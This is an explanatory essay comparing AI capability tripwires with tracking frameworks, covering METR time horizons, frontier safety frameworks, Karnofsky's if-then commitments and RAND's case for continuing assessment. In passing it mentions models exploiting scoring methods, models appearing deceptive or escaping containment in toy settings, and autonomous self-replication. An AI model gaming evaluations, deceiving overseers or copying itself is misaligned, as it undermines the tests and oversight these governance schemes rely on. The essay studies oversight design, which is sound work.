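# Tripwires or tracking: whether AI capability indicators should trigger set responses or structure continuing assessment

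## Indicators, thresholds and triggers

AI capability indicators are observable measures of what AI systems can do, or of how far people use them to do it. Examples include test scores, the length of the tasks that a system completes alone, and the share of AI research that AI carries out. Companies use indicators to judge when a model needs stronger safeguards, and governments use them to judge when a plan is out of date. When an indicator changes, a rule may require a response chosen beforehand, or people may meet to debate what the change means and then choose a response. The usual terms don't clearly separate these two designs. For example, some documents use "trigger" for an event that requires a safeguard, while others use it for one that requires a meeting.

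### The four parts of a scheme

Any such scheme has four parts: the indicator, the threshold, the person or body that decides whether the indicator has reached the threshold, and the action that follows. One example of an indicator is the length of software task that an AI model can finish alone. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, posts the best-known measurements on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

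METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and records how long they take; for the rest it estimates the time. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which gives the probability of success p(t) on a task that takes a human expert time t. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) = 0.5. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, since a model typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. It is also an average over uneven results. One GPT-5 agent had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

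An illustrative threshold might be a 50% horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks. Whether a model is near that threshold depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it. METR uses self-contained tasks that a program can score. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks, so the set could not have shown whether a model had reached 80 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead fixes the length of the task and reports the success rate. On research tasks inside the company that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded an estimated 46%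 of the time in October, up from 23% in March. That corresponds to a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. The two sources differ in models and scoring, so their results cannot be compared exactly, but 80 hours is clearly much further off by OpenAI's measure than by METR's.

Both are capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified task. Testers usually have to measure dangerous abilities indirectly. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky considers a model that could coach a novice in making a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal evaluation, which nobody can run, would give some novices the model and others only textbooks and search engines, and count how many in each group succeeded. Evaluators could instead set laboratory exercises with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the part of the AI to learn which steps are hardest. Mostly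 they ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A poor score on these questions is decent evidence that the model could not do the real task, provided the testers tried seriously to get its best performance, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it could.

That asymmetry affects where people set thresholds. A threshold is a stated level of an indicator, or of the capability behind it, that someone treats as significant. "80 hours" is a threshold on an indicator, while "able to guide a novice to a working weapon" is a threshold on a capability and can only be applied using indicators. Because the tests are easier than the harmful task people are worried about, many schemes add a buffer, a safety margin that triggers the response early. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of practices for AI companies, suggests setting lower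 thresholds for this purpose. If 80 hours were the level of real concern, a company might act at 40.

The same document contains a good test for the question of who decides. Several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met the threshold. Even the time horizon needs some human judgement, because METR's reviewers check and re-score runs in which the model may have gained its score by exploiting the scoring method. Broader thresholds, such as the AI company Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research, need far more judgement. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, meeting that threshold requires the company to observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause.

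In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own name, read a METR investigation as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious, finding it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A document from the day before had said that Anthropic's newest released model did not meet it. These positions need not contradict one another, since the wording "observe or expect" allows for several. But when a scheme names no judge, or names one whom others distrust, people can disagree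 this much before anyone considers what to do.

### How strong a response

Responses range from taking an action that nobody can stop to publishing a number on a web page. The table shows four responses of different strengths to a model reaching a time horizon of 80 hours.

| Strength | What follows at 80 hours | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | The release system blocks the model, and no one can overrule it | Tripwire |
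| Action unless someone justifies an exception | The developer withholds the model unless a named official gives written reasons for releasing it | Tripwire |
| Compulsory review | A named body must reopen its plans by a set date, and may leave them as they are | Reassessment trigger |
| Publication only | The figure appears in the next scheduled update | Tracking framework |

A tripwire, then, is a threshold tied in advance to a specific response that is due once a model crosses it. *The Moral Check* (2026), a proposal for AI governance, contains about as pure a version as one could write down:

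$$G(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{I}(\text{Breached}(t_i, m) = \text{False})$$

Here m is a model and t₁ to tₖ are hazard thresholds. Each factor is 1 if the model stays within the threshold during red-teaming (testing by people who try to make it misbehave) and 0 if it does not. A single breach therefore makes the whole product 0, and the model loses the credential it needs for deployment. The formula is meant to take this decision away from people whose judgement may be compromised. It automates only the loss of the credential, since people still choose the thresholds and conduct the red-teaming.

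A softer kind of tripwire shifts the burden of proof. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes in a survey of such rules that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). The presumption stands until someone rebuts it, so whoever wants an exception has to argue for it, whereas under a compulsory review whoever wants action has to make the case.

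Most tripwires in use are in frontier safety frameworks, policies in which a developer publishes how it will test its most capable models and what safeguards those models will require. The usual examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the if-then commitment as a key part of these frameworks. It is a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with delay if they are not. Some clauses are less definite, such as the one in Microsoft's framework that, in that report's summary, requires "further review and mitigations" for models rated High or Critical, and so combines action with further assessment.

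A reassessment trigger requires someone to reassess the situation but doesn't set the conclusion in advance. The term comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Its two examples are AI systems that complete multiweek software projects on their own, which is close to the 80-hour level, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would force planners to revise assumptions that rest on slow progress.

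Publishing an indicator does not commit anyone to a response. METR attaches no response to its time horizons, and OpenAI attaches none to its success rates, though OpenAI does want AI companies to have a legal duty to track and report such figures. A tracking framework adds a fixed set of indicators, a regular date for reviewing them, and a stated question that each indicator helps answer. Like a reassessment trigger, it leads to a meeting, but the meeting takes place on the scheduled date even if a time horizon reaches 80 hours before then.

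The word "threshold" can apply to any of these. A US executive order, since revoked, used training computation as its indicator, as the EU AI Act does, but set the threshold ten times higher and attached a duty to report. The existence of a threshold therefore does not show how strongly a government or company means to respond.

### Naming levels and fixing responses

Tripwires involve two decisions that people often treat as one: whether to name levels in advance and whether to fix responses in advance. The UK government's menu lists these as separate practices, and a scheme can adopt either without the other.

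The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework defined "critical capability levels" at which a model might pose severe risks and set out a range of possible safeguards. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, it left the company to match safeguards to levels case by case. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, had tied safeguards to specific levels. For the time horizon, DeepMind's approach would mean announcing 80 hours as a significant level without yet saying what the company would do when a model reached it.

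Roughly the reverse also happens, when a response is ready but no stated level triggers it. Defence planners write contingency plans for attacks whose probability they cannot agree on. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes a British exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment, that tests whether government could respond to a crisis, alongside the usual ranking of threats by likelihood and impact. A government could prepare an emergency plan for models that do two weeks of software work unaided, rehearse it, and leave ministers to judge when to use it.

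The RAND report recommends concrete triggers for reassessment and a few chapters later warns against "trip wires". These positions are consistent because the report accepts naming levels in advance but objects to fixing the responses. Some objections also apply to only one of these decisions. The objection that nobody can say beforehand which level will matter is about naming levels, so it applies to reassessment triggers as much as to tripwires. Someone who argues that the right response will depend on circumstances is objecting only to fixed responses. Uncertainty about dates, which people sometimes raise against both, is not a reason to reject either, because a rule for what happens at 80 hours works the same way whether models get there next spring or in ten years.

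### Three users

An AI company governing its own models is in the simplest position, because it controls the model and can delay a release or add safeguards at once, and it sees test results before anyone else does. It also usually judges for itself whether a model has reached its threshold, and its rule binds nobody else. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two releases of April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber capability under its framework, and safeguards and a restricted-access programme followed. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same cyberattack exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but triggered no protocol in Anthropic's policy because that policy had no cyber threshold.

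A regulator judges other organisations' models, and it has to treat companies alike and defend its decisions against legal challenge. This favours indicators that an outsider can count, which is one reason to use training computation, even though it is only a proxy for what a model can do. The time horizon would be harder to use because the result depends partly on the software that gives the model its tools and on how much effort the testers put into getting good performance. A regulator that wrote "80 hours" into a rule would have to specify the test conditions too. But a rule that covers every developer in a market partly addresses the concern that if one company pauses alone, its competitors will carry on. And if the regulator runs the tests, the objection that developers mark their own work no longer applies.

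A government planning its strategy can act through budgets, intelligence services, schools, export rules and diplomacy, but it has no model to withhold, and an 80-hour reading does not obviously call for any one of these tools. The worry that the right response depends on circumstances is therefore more serious for a government than for a company deciding whether to release a model without a particular safeguard. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, asked governments to build the capacity to measure AI, by gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and to monitor it, by repeating the measurements to detect changes. They wanted early warning but did not specify what response a warning should trigger.

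Even within one government, the useful indicator differs by department. Sarma and colleagues propose that security policy respond to demonstrated capabilities, research funding stay steady whatever the forecasts, and labour policy follow observed effects such as displacement and wage changes. METR cautions that a long time horizon does not mean that AI can automate jobs, since most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. A labour ministry that released retraining money when the time horizon reached 80 hours might therefore be years early. Waiting for job losses is also risky because, as the RAND report adds, retraining programmes and insurance systems take years to build and must exist before the losses begin.

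## The case for tripwires

Supporters of tripwires want developers and governments to choose their response to a dangerous AI capability before any model has it. They fear that if developers and governments wait, the safeguards won't be ready and the people choosing will have strong reasons to carry on anyway.

### From METR's proposal to the Carnegie papers

Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, traces the idea to early 2023, when METR, where he directs policy, developed it with advisers including the AI researcher Paul Christiano. METR, then called ARC Evals, published it that September in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would have to stop deploying or improving its models until those protections were adequate.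 METR asked developers to specify what observations would mark the limit, what protections they needed, how they would test for early warning signs, whether they were prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check on them. Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier, and in *Responsible Capability Scaling* it highlighted its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures were insufficient for its models.

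In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to a version of tripwires at a summit in Seoul by signing the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024). Each company promises to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. The thresholds apply to the risk that remains after safeguards, so a company that trusts its safeguards can keep releasing more capable models without reaching one. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds.

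Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR with its proposal, then wrote two papers for the Carnegie Endowment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (September 2024) works through a single commitment in detail and credits the phrase "if-then commitments" to an earlier paper. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024) discusses where tripwires should go. In the December paper, Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

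### The weapons-advice example

Karnofsky's example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines it advising someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Changing any of these figures moves the threshold. OpenAI's framework at the time assumed someone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course. That person needs less help, so a somewhat weaker model could cross OpenAI's threshold.

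A developer whose model has the capability may deploy it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. To check the model's refusals, a red team tries to extract dangerous advice, and the safeguards count as sufficient only if the team fails. The developer may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can train away its refusals. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it, and would probably have to pause development as soon as it saw warning signs.

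Since nobody can run the ideal experiment, testers use substitutes, from slow, expensive laboratory work to cheap sets of questions. They can have a human expert play the part of the model and advise novices over a chat service, then turn the transcripts into automatic tests. They also learn whether remote advice helps novices much, which the whole threat depends on.

In the December paper, Karnofsky adds the "limit eval", the hardest test someone could in principle run within a year or so. One example is testing whether a model can coach an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. The limit eval provides a logical basis for tests that are easier to run, because a model with the dangerous capability should pass the limit eval and therefore any easier test of a skill it requires. Passing the limit eval doesn't prove that the model has the capability, but no practical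 test could then show that it doesn't, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume there is a strong possibility that it does and act on that assumption.

The buffer covers the gap between one round of testing and the next. The Carnegie Endowment paper quotes figures from Anthropic's 2023 policy, which measured training in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic planned to test each time effective compute grew fourfold, and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level that would trigger a response and the level of concern. A model that just missed the trigger in one round would have four times the effective compute by the next, which would still leave it a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 below the level of concern. This works only if capability grows fairly smoothly with effective compute, since a sudden jump could use up the whole buffer between tests.

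Anthropic set the test threshold for its Claude 3 models low enough that passing it would prompt a discussion with experts and a review of transcripts to decide whether the model was dangerous or the threshold was too cautious. With this early tripwire, reassessment would therefore come before any set response.

### Choosing where to put a tripwire

Karnofsky gives five criteria for a good tripwire. There should be a plausible account of how the capability would cause harm, and the capability might emerge fairly soon. Its description should be precise enough to guide the design of a limit eval. Without safeguards, the capability should create a nontrivial likelihood of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. Fraud might not qualify because banks would probably improve their defences after the early incidents. The safeguards should also be hard to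 put in place, because a developer can adopt quick and cheap ones as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, without a conditional promise.

He then proposes six candidates, which he describes as starting points for discussion.

| Capability | Hardest practical test | Response Karnofsky suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a novice on a chemical or biological weapon as well as an expert could | Novices attempt safe tasks of similar difficulty | Reliable refusals and secure weights |
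| Raising mid-level state weapons programmes to the level of top experts in 2023 | People with some training attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts | The same, but strong enough to resist states |
| Raising a mid-level state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Experts attack organisations that have agreed to it | Assess the help to attackers and defenders before wide release |
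| Finding valuable software vulnerabilities dramatically faster | Researchers use the model, and testers measure their rate of discovery | Much the same assessment |
| Dramatically cheaper professional persuasion | Randomised trials against methods such as television adverts | A closer review, which might end in restricting this use or in allowing it widely |
| Doing the work of a leading company's AI research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | Tasks from real AI research, plus signs of acceleration | Prepare in advance for many risks, including theft by states |

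The responses in the last column are much less definite than the word "tripwire" suggests. For the two cyber capabilities and for persuasion, the response begins with a review whose result Karnofsky leaves open, so these are closer to reassessment triggers. He comes close to fixing the action in advance only for the weapons capabilities, where he had a clear idea of which safeguards would reduce the risk. A model that finds vulnerabilities, by contrast, might help defenders as much as attackers.

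### Premise: people who disagree about timing can agree on a conditional

METR aimed its proposal both at people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and at people who thought it too early to worry. Sceptics who think no dangerous capability will appear should expect the proposal to require little beyond testing, while worried people get a promise of action if one does appear. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, calls the approach "worldview-agnostic".

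The Seoul signatures are some evidence for this premise, since the signatories included companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. But signing required little of them while no model was thought to be near a threshold. The companies had promised to publish frameworks by a summit in February 2025, and that December METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories that had not.

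The bargain also depends on people disagreeing mainly about when capabilities will arrive. Sceptics who expect false alarms will expect pointless safeguards and delays, and METR admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that avoided false alarms. People who think the danger is huge and close will reply that no test can fully rule out a capability, which Karnofsky accepts. Others may agree on the timing but disagree about whether to restrict the capability. Models with public weights are the hardest case, because anyone can remove their safeguards. The weapons commitment would seem to forbid publishing such a model, and Karnofsky leaves open whether that would be worth the loss to research and innovation.

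### Premise: safeguards take longer to build than capabilities take to appear

Karnofsky (2025) writes in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that many potential risks have not emerged yet but could emerge quickly. Safeguards take longer to develop. In 2024 nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing nearly everything, and protecting model weights against a determined state takes long preparation. Someone on a team of about 30 told Painter that the team might have had to halt its research and move everyone onto security. Legislation is slower still, and Transformer warns that lawmakers may be too late if they begin only after a model has crossed a tripwire and then need another 24 months.

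All this is a good reason to start early, but a company can start early without committing to a set response in advance. A tripwire adds pressure to do the work early. If a model crosses it before the safeguards are ready, the result is a pause, so a company that expects missing safeguards to delay its next model has a commercial reason to pay for them now. The tripwire then works as a forcing function, a rule that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off.

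Painter says he has seen these policies lead companies to put more staff and money into security and safety. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time. This evidence is only suggestive, because both have an interest in the policies looking effective and neither offers a comparison with a company that had no such policy. The pressure to invest also lasts only as long as people inside the company believe it would pause.

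### Premise: a decision made in advance resists motivated reasoning

By the time a model reaches a threshold, its developer has spent heavily on it and rivals may be about to release their own. The people in charge then have a strong incentive to find the evidence of danger inconclusive. They can probably judge more fairly if they set the rule a year or two earlier, when nobody knows which model it will restrict.

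Voluntary rules seem to give weak protection against this. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* draws on a watchdog group's tracking of company policies and their violations. In recent months the group had found a consistent pattern in which companies seemed to set commitments aside when they conflicted with releasing a model. In 2025, Painter thought it "quite likely" that developers would feel pressure to break their own limits because someone else was breaking theirs.

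A company can also rewrite its rule. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, defends vague early commitments as a sort of minimum viable product, a rough first version improved through use. He wanted companies to revise them faster. Frequent revision makes sense as a way to learn, but it conflicts with the aim of binding the company. A commitment that a company can revise every few months will do little to constrain it when compliance becomes burdensome. The Seoul signatories did promise to explain changes publicly, which gives outsiders some chance of telling a correction from a retreat.

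Even if the rule stays the same, developers can shift their motivated reasoning from the response to the test. When the required response is burdensome, the easiest way to avoid it is to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Painter worried that developers would end up making "half-spirited efforts" to show that capable models were incapable. A fixed response is therefore much more useful when somebody other than the developer judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, and when the developer can't change the rule alone.

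### Premise: a stated target tells evaluators what to measure

An agreed tripwire gives testers the clear job of finding out whether a model is close to it. Companies seem to want this, since Painter says they often ask METR which tests can stand in for each capability in their policies.

Even when a tripwire is clearly defined, it may be impossible to test whether a model has crossed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can establish a minimum for what a model can do but not a maximum. Painter gives the example of METR, which set out to build AI research tasks that would take a human expert eight hours. Models did roughly as well on them as the experts had done after two hours. Because even tasks this long were likely to become too easy, he thought developers might have to base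 some tripwire conditions on other evidence, such as how much a company uses AI in its own research, or reports of incidents.

This premise mostly supports naming capability levels in advance, and a supporter of tracking could accept nearly all of it. The one added benefit of fixing the response is that testers know how much depends on the result, and so how much effort accuracy is worth.

### Premise: company practice can become regulation

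METR hoped that several developers would write policies, outsiders would criticise those policies, and regulators could later draw on tested methods and experienced staff. In Karnofsky's example timeline, regulators could build on proven practices in perhaps two years, or around autumn 2026.

Transformer distinguishes three ways to enforce such promises: leaving them voluntary, requiring companies to write and obey their own, or having governments write them. It favours the second approach, which SB 1047, a Californian bill, also took. Karnofsky similarly proposed that laws require general features such as outside audits and leave the details to companies, because a company can revise its policy whenever it likes, while each change to a law means a new political fight.

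By July 2026 part of this had happened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to decide. The timing suggests that by then the law was shaping company practice at least as much as company practice was shaping the law. There is also a risk that regulators will treat what companies volunteered as the most they can reasonably demand. METR expected outsiders to want higher standards, and Painter said he didn't want governments to be too influenced by what companies had been willing to promise.

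### The limits Karnofsky conceded

Karnofsky changed his view of these commitments in 2026, but his Carnegie Endowment paper of September 2024 already listed serious weaknesses in them. He called the work "experimenting and prototyping" and thought many of the tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. If extremely dangerous capabilities arrived in the next few years, he wrote, nobody should assume that the commitments would be good enough to contain them. This is a problem for the argument about lead time, because supporters most want a tripwire when progress is fast. He replied that the realistic alternative to a rough commitment was usually no commitment, and that some safeguards, such as securing model weights, would help against many threats, including unforeseen ones.

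He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thought the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. Although a leading advocate of tripwires, he also considered if-then commitments a poor fit for risks that build up through many small incidents. Such incidents are hard to anticipate, and no single release marks the point at which a developer should have stopped. He suggested that people may do better to notice these harms and react to them, an approach close to tracking.

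The remaining problem is competition. A developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, so Karnofsky suggested an escape clause, which releases a developer from its commitment if competitors do not keep a similar one. In his short version, the developer may stop complying if an actor outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. METR's version also requires the developer to first exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, and then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling is no longer safe. A developer could use the short version quietly, relying on its own guess about a rival's unreleased work, whereas using METR's version would itself raise a public alarm. Painter hoped that if several companies raised that alarm together, governments would impose the limits on all of them.

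### Lines people might have drawn in 2020

Another worry is that without written thresholds, people will get used to each new capability as it arrives. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers act as if they had made commitments a few years ago. Its example is an imagined 2020 commitment to pause if an AI appeared deceptive or misaligned, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some degree of agency. According to the post, models have now done or nearly done all of these things, so companies should stop development until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have fully implemented them. The post argues that a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause, even if models may not really have crossed these thresholds.

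An obvious weakness of this argument is that somebody chose these lines after models had arguably crossed them. The lines also do badly on Karnofsky's criteria, because "some degree" of agency describes no particular route to harm, gives no estimate of damage and could not guide a limit eval. If developers had adopted that rule in 2020, it would have stopped them at a level that many people now regard as an ordinary product feature. A supporter of tracking could use the same example to show how bad people are at predicting which level will matter.

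The worry about drifting standards survives this objection, but real documents are better evidence for it than imagined promises. One of the two examples of dangerous capabilities in METR's 2023 proposal was autonomous replication, in which an AI acquires resources and copies itself. By 2025, Painter worried more about AI that automates AI research, because with such AI nobody could put a confident limit on how fast other dangerous capabilities would follow. He presents this as a change of mind for a reason, and it may well be one, but outsiders can examine the reason only because METR had written down the earlier line.

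## The case for tracking without automatic responses

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar run of passed milestones. AI systems have done several things that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, yet governments did not change policy dramatically after any of them. Sarma and colleagues see this as a reason to be wary of tying responses to indicators at all, though supporters of tripwires might see it as a sign of slipping standards. Sarma and colleagues want officials to follow a set of indicators, discuss them in common terms, and decide what to do once they know more about the situation.

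### The argument and its origin

The report is mainly about forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Their case against tripwires takes up one paragraph of the sixth chapter. Written out, it has four premises:

1. AI systems passed professional exams, reached top scores on tests meant to stay hard for years, and won users very quickly, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these milestones.
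2. It is hard to specify in advance which level of capability will matter.
3. When a system reaches a level, people dispute what that means.
4. The right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that the value of indicators lies in structuring continuing assessment and building a shared vocabulary, "not in pre-committing to specific responses". They argue that governments did little partly because thresholds are hard to choose and interpret. They cite no study for any of their premises in the paragraph that makes this argument.

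Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models wrote most of the report's prose. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 wrote drafts from the lead researcher's outlines. The human researchers directed the work, checked facts and citations, and revised the text with the models' help over many rounds. They say human judgement guided every substantive decision. They caught errors that included references to papers that did not exist and claims without adequate support. They saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but they remained alert to blind spots the models might share.

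The three models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, companies that tripwires would restrict. Nothing in the report suggests that this shaped the passage, but it is a reason to judge the argument on its premises rather than on RAND's reputation.

### What the milestones can prove

No tripwire failed in the history that Sarma and colleagues describe, because governments had not tied any response to those milestones. They remained free to decide how to respond, roughly as the report recommends, but without the organised tracking. Supporters of tripwires can also cite this history, because officials with that freedom changed little as one milestone after another passed, and advance commitments are meant to prevent that.

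But this reading is right only if officials should have done more. Passing a professional exam and gaining users quickly would both fail Karnofsky's criteria for a good tripwire, because neither indicates a route to catastrophic harm. If nothing dangerous had happened, officials may have been right to do little, and well-chosen tripwires would not have been triggered.

The best reply on RAND's behalf is that the history is evidence of how hard it is to foresee which capabilities will warrant a drastic response. A government choosing tripwires in 2018 might well have picked the passing of professional exams, which would have looked like a turning point at the time. It would then have been committed to a drastic response to systems that didn't call for one. On this reading, the first premise supports the second fairly well for tripwires based on general signs of intelligence. The support is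 much weaker for a tripwire on weapons advice, where the concern is a particular kind of harm and not how impressive the system seems.

The report also doesn't compare its explanation of government inaction with other plausible ones. Officials may have lacked technical staff or had more urgent problems. If so, a better set of indicators might change little, because a government that ignored striking test results could also ignore a well-organised table of them. Sarma and colleagues partly concede this. They note that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, and they expect that linking forecasts to planning will require direction from senior officials. Tracking therefore needs at least a requirement that officials look at the results.

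### Choosing a level and recognising it

AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, written after OpenAI released its o3 model, makes a fuller case against general capability thresholds. The essay argues that a company announcing it had built AGI would not be an "actionable event" for businesses or governments. Its central distinction is between capability, what a system can do on specified tasks, and power, its ability to change the world around it. Power depends on what people connect the system to and how closely they supervise it. Two organisations could run the same model with very different consequences, so nobody can determine those consequences from the model alone on the day it is released.

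The essay contrasts this with the first nuclear weapons. Once the bomb had exploded, nobody could doubt that it worked, and its use had immediate effects. AI abilities are uneven, which makes any general level harder to recognise. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system better than people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% are.

A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI ran into these difficulties. It in effect set a tripwire, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over the years. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is too loose to settle a commercial dispute. According to press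 reports, a 2023 agreement instead counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Profit is easier to measure, but it reflects commercial success at least as much as capability.

In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The same deal extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so the panel's verdict mattered much less. In April 2026 Microsoft published terms under which OpenAI's payments to it continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison interprets these terms as ending the AGI clause.

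This is a clear case of a threshold that two well-advised companies couldn't make workable, or no longer wanted. It is also close to the worst case, because few terms in AI are vaguer than AGI and both companies had billions of dollars at stake. Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, suggests dropping the term and specifying as precisely as possible which milestone would change things and why. One of her examples is fully automated AI research, which could greatly speed up progress.

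AI Snake Oil strongly criticizes general thresholds but still calls for early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating loop. The essay expresses doubt that AI could speed up AI research without limit, but acknowledges that this doubt may be wrong. It doesn't specify what should follow a warning.

Greater precision helps people choose a capability level, but they can still dispute whether a model has reached it. Under tracking, people also disagree about what the evidence means, and they have to decide how to respond as well. Anyone who dislikes the likely response can delay that decision by prolonging the dispute over the evidence. But less depends on each test result under tracking, which may make people more honest about it. Whether that outweighs the extra room for delay probably depends on how much time there is.

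### Judgement that comes in time

Exercises that RAND ran in 2024, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), give some support to the claim that the right response depends on context. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. A test score could not have settled that disagreement, because it was about the effects of the technology and the behaviour of rival states. The exercises also show why a shared vocabulary matters, since some participants were in effect answering different questions.

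The same exercises show a weakness in leaving the response open. The aggressive response would have required officials to bypass the US government's normal processes. Flexibility is useful only if someone acts while there is still a choice to make, and the RAND report contains good evidence that this is difficult. Four leading developers released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report* needed two updates that autumn because its annual cycle was too slow. Sarma and colleagues conclude that yearly assessments will be inadequate if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and they want much more frequent monitoring. That would help governments notice changes sooner, but it would not help ministries and legislatures agree on a response any faster.

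A defender of tracking can answer that officials may prepare responses without promising to use them. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, following another RAND exercise on a scenario called "Viral Uplift". It proposes that the government build capabilities such as better biological surveillance and monitoring of how AI spreads, along with playbooks for using them. An official with a playbook can choose among options that have already been worked out.

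Playbooks can make up for slow planning but not for reluctance to act, since somebody still has to decide to use one. For a government with many possible tools, playbooks probably provide most of the benefit of a tripwire. They help much less when a company has a finished model, a launch date and a worrying test result.

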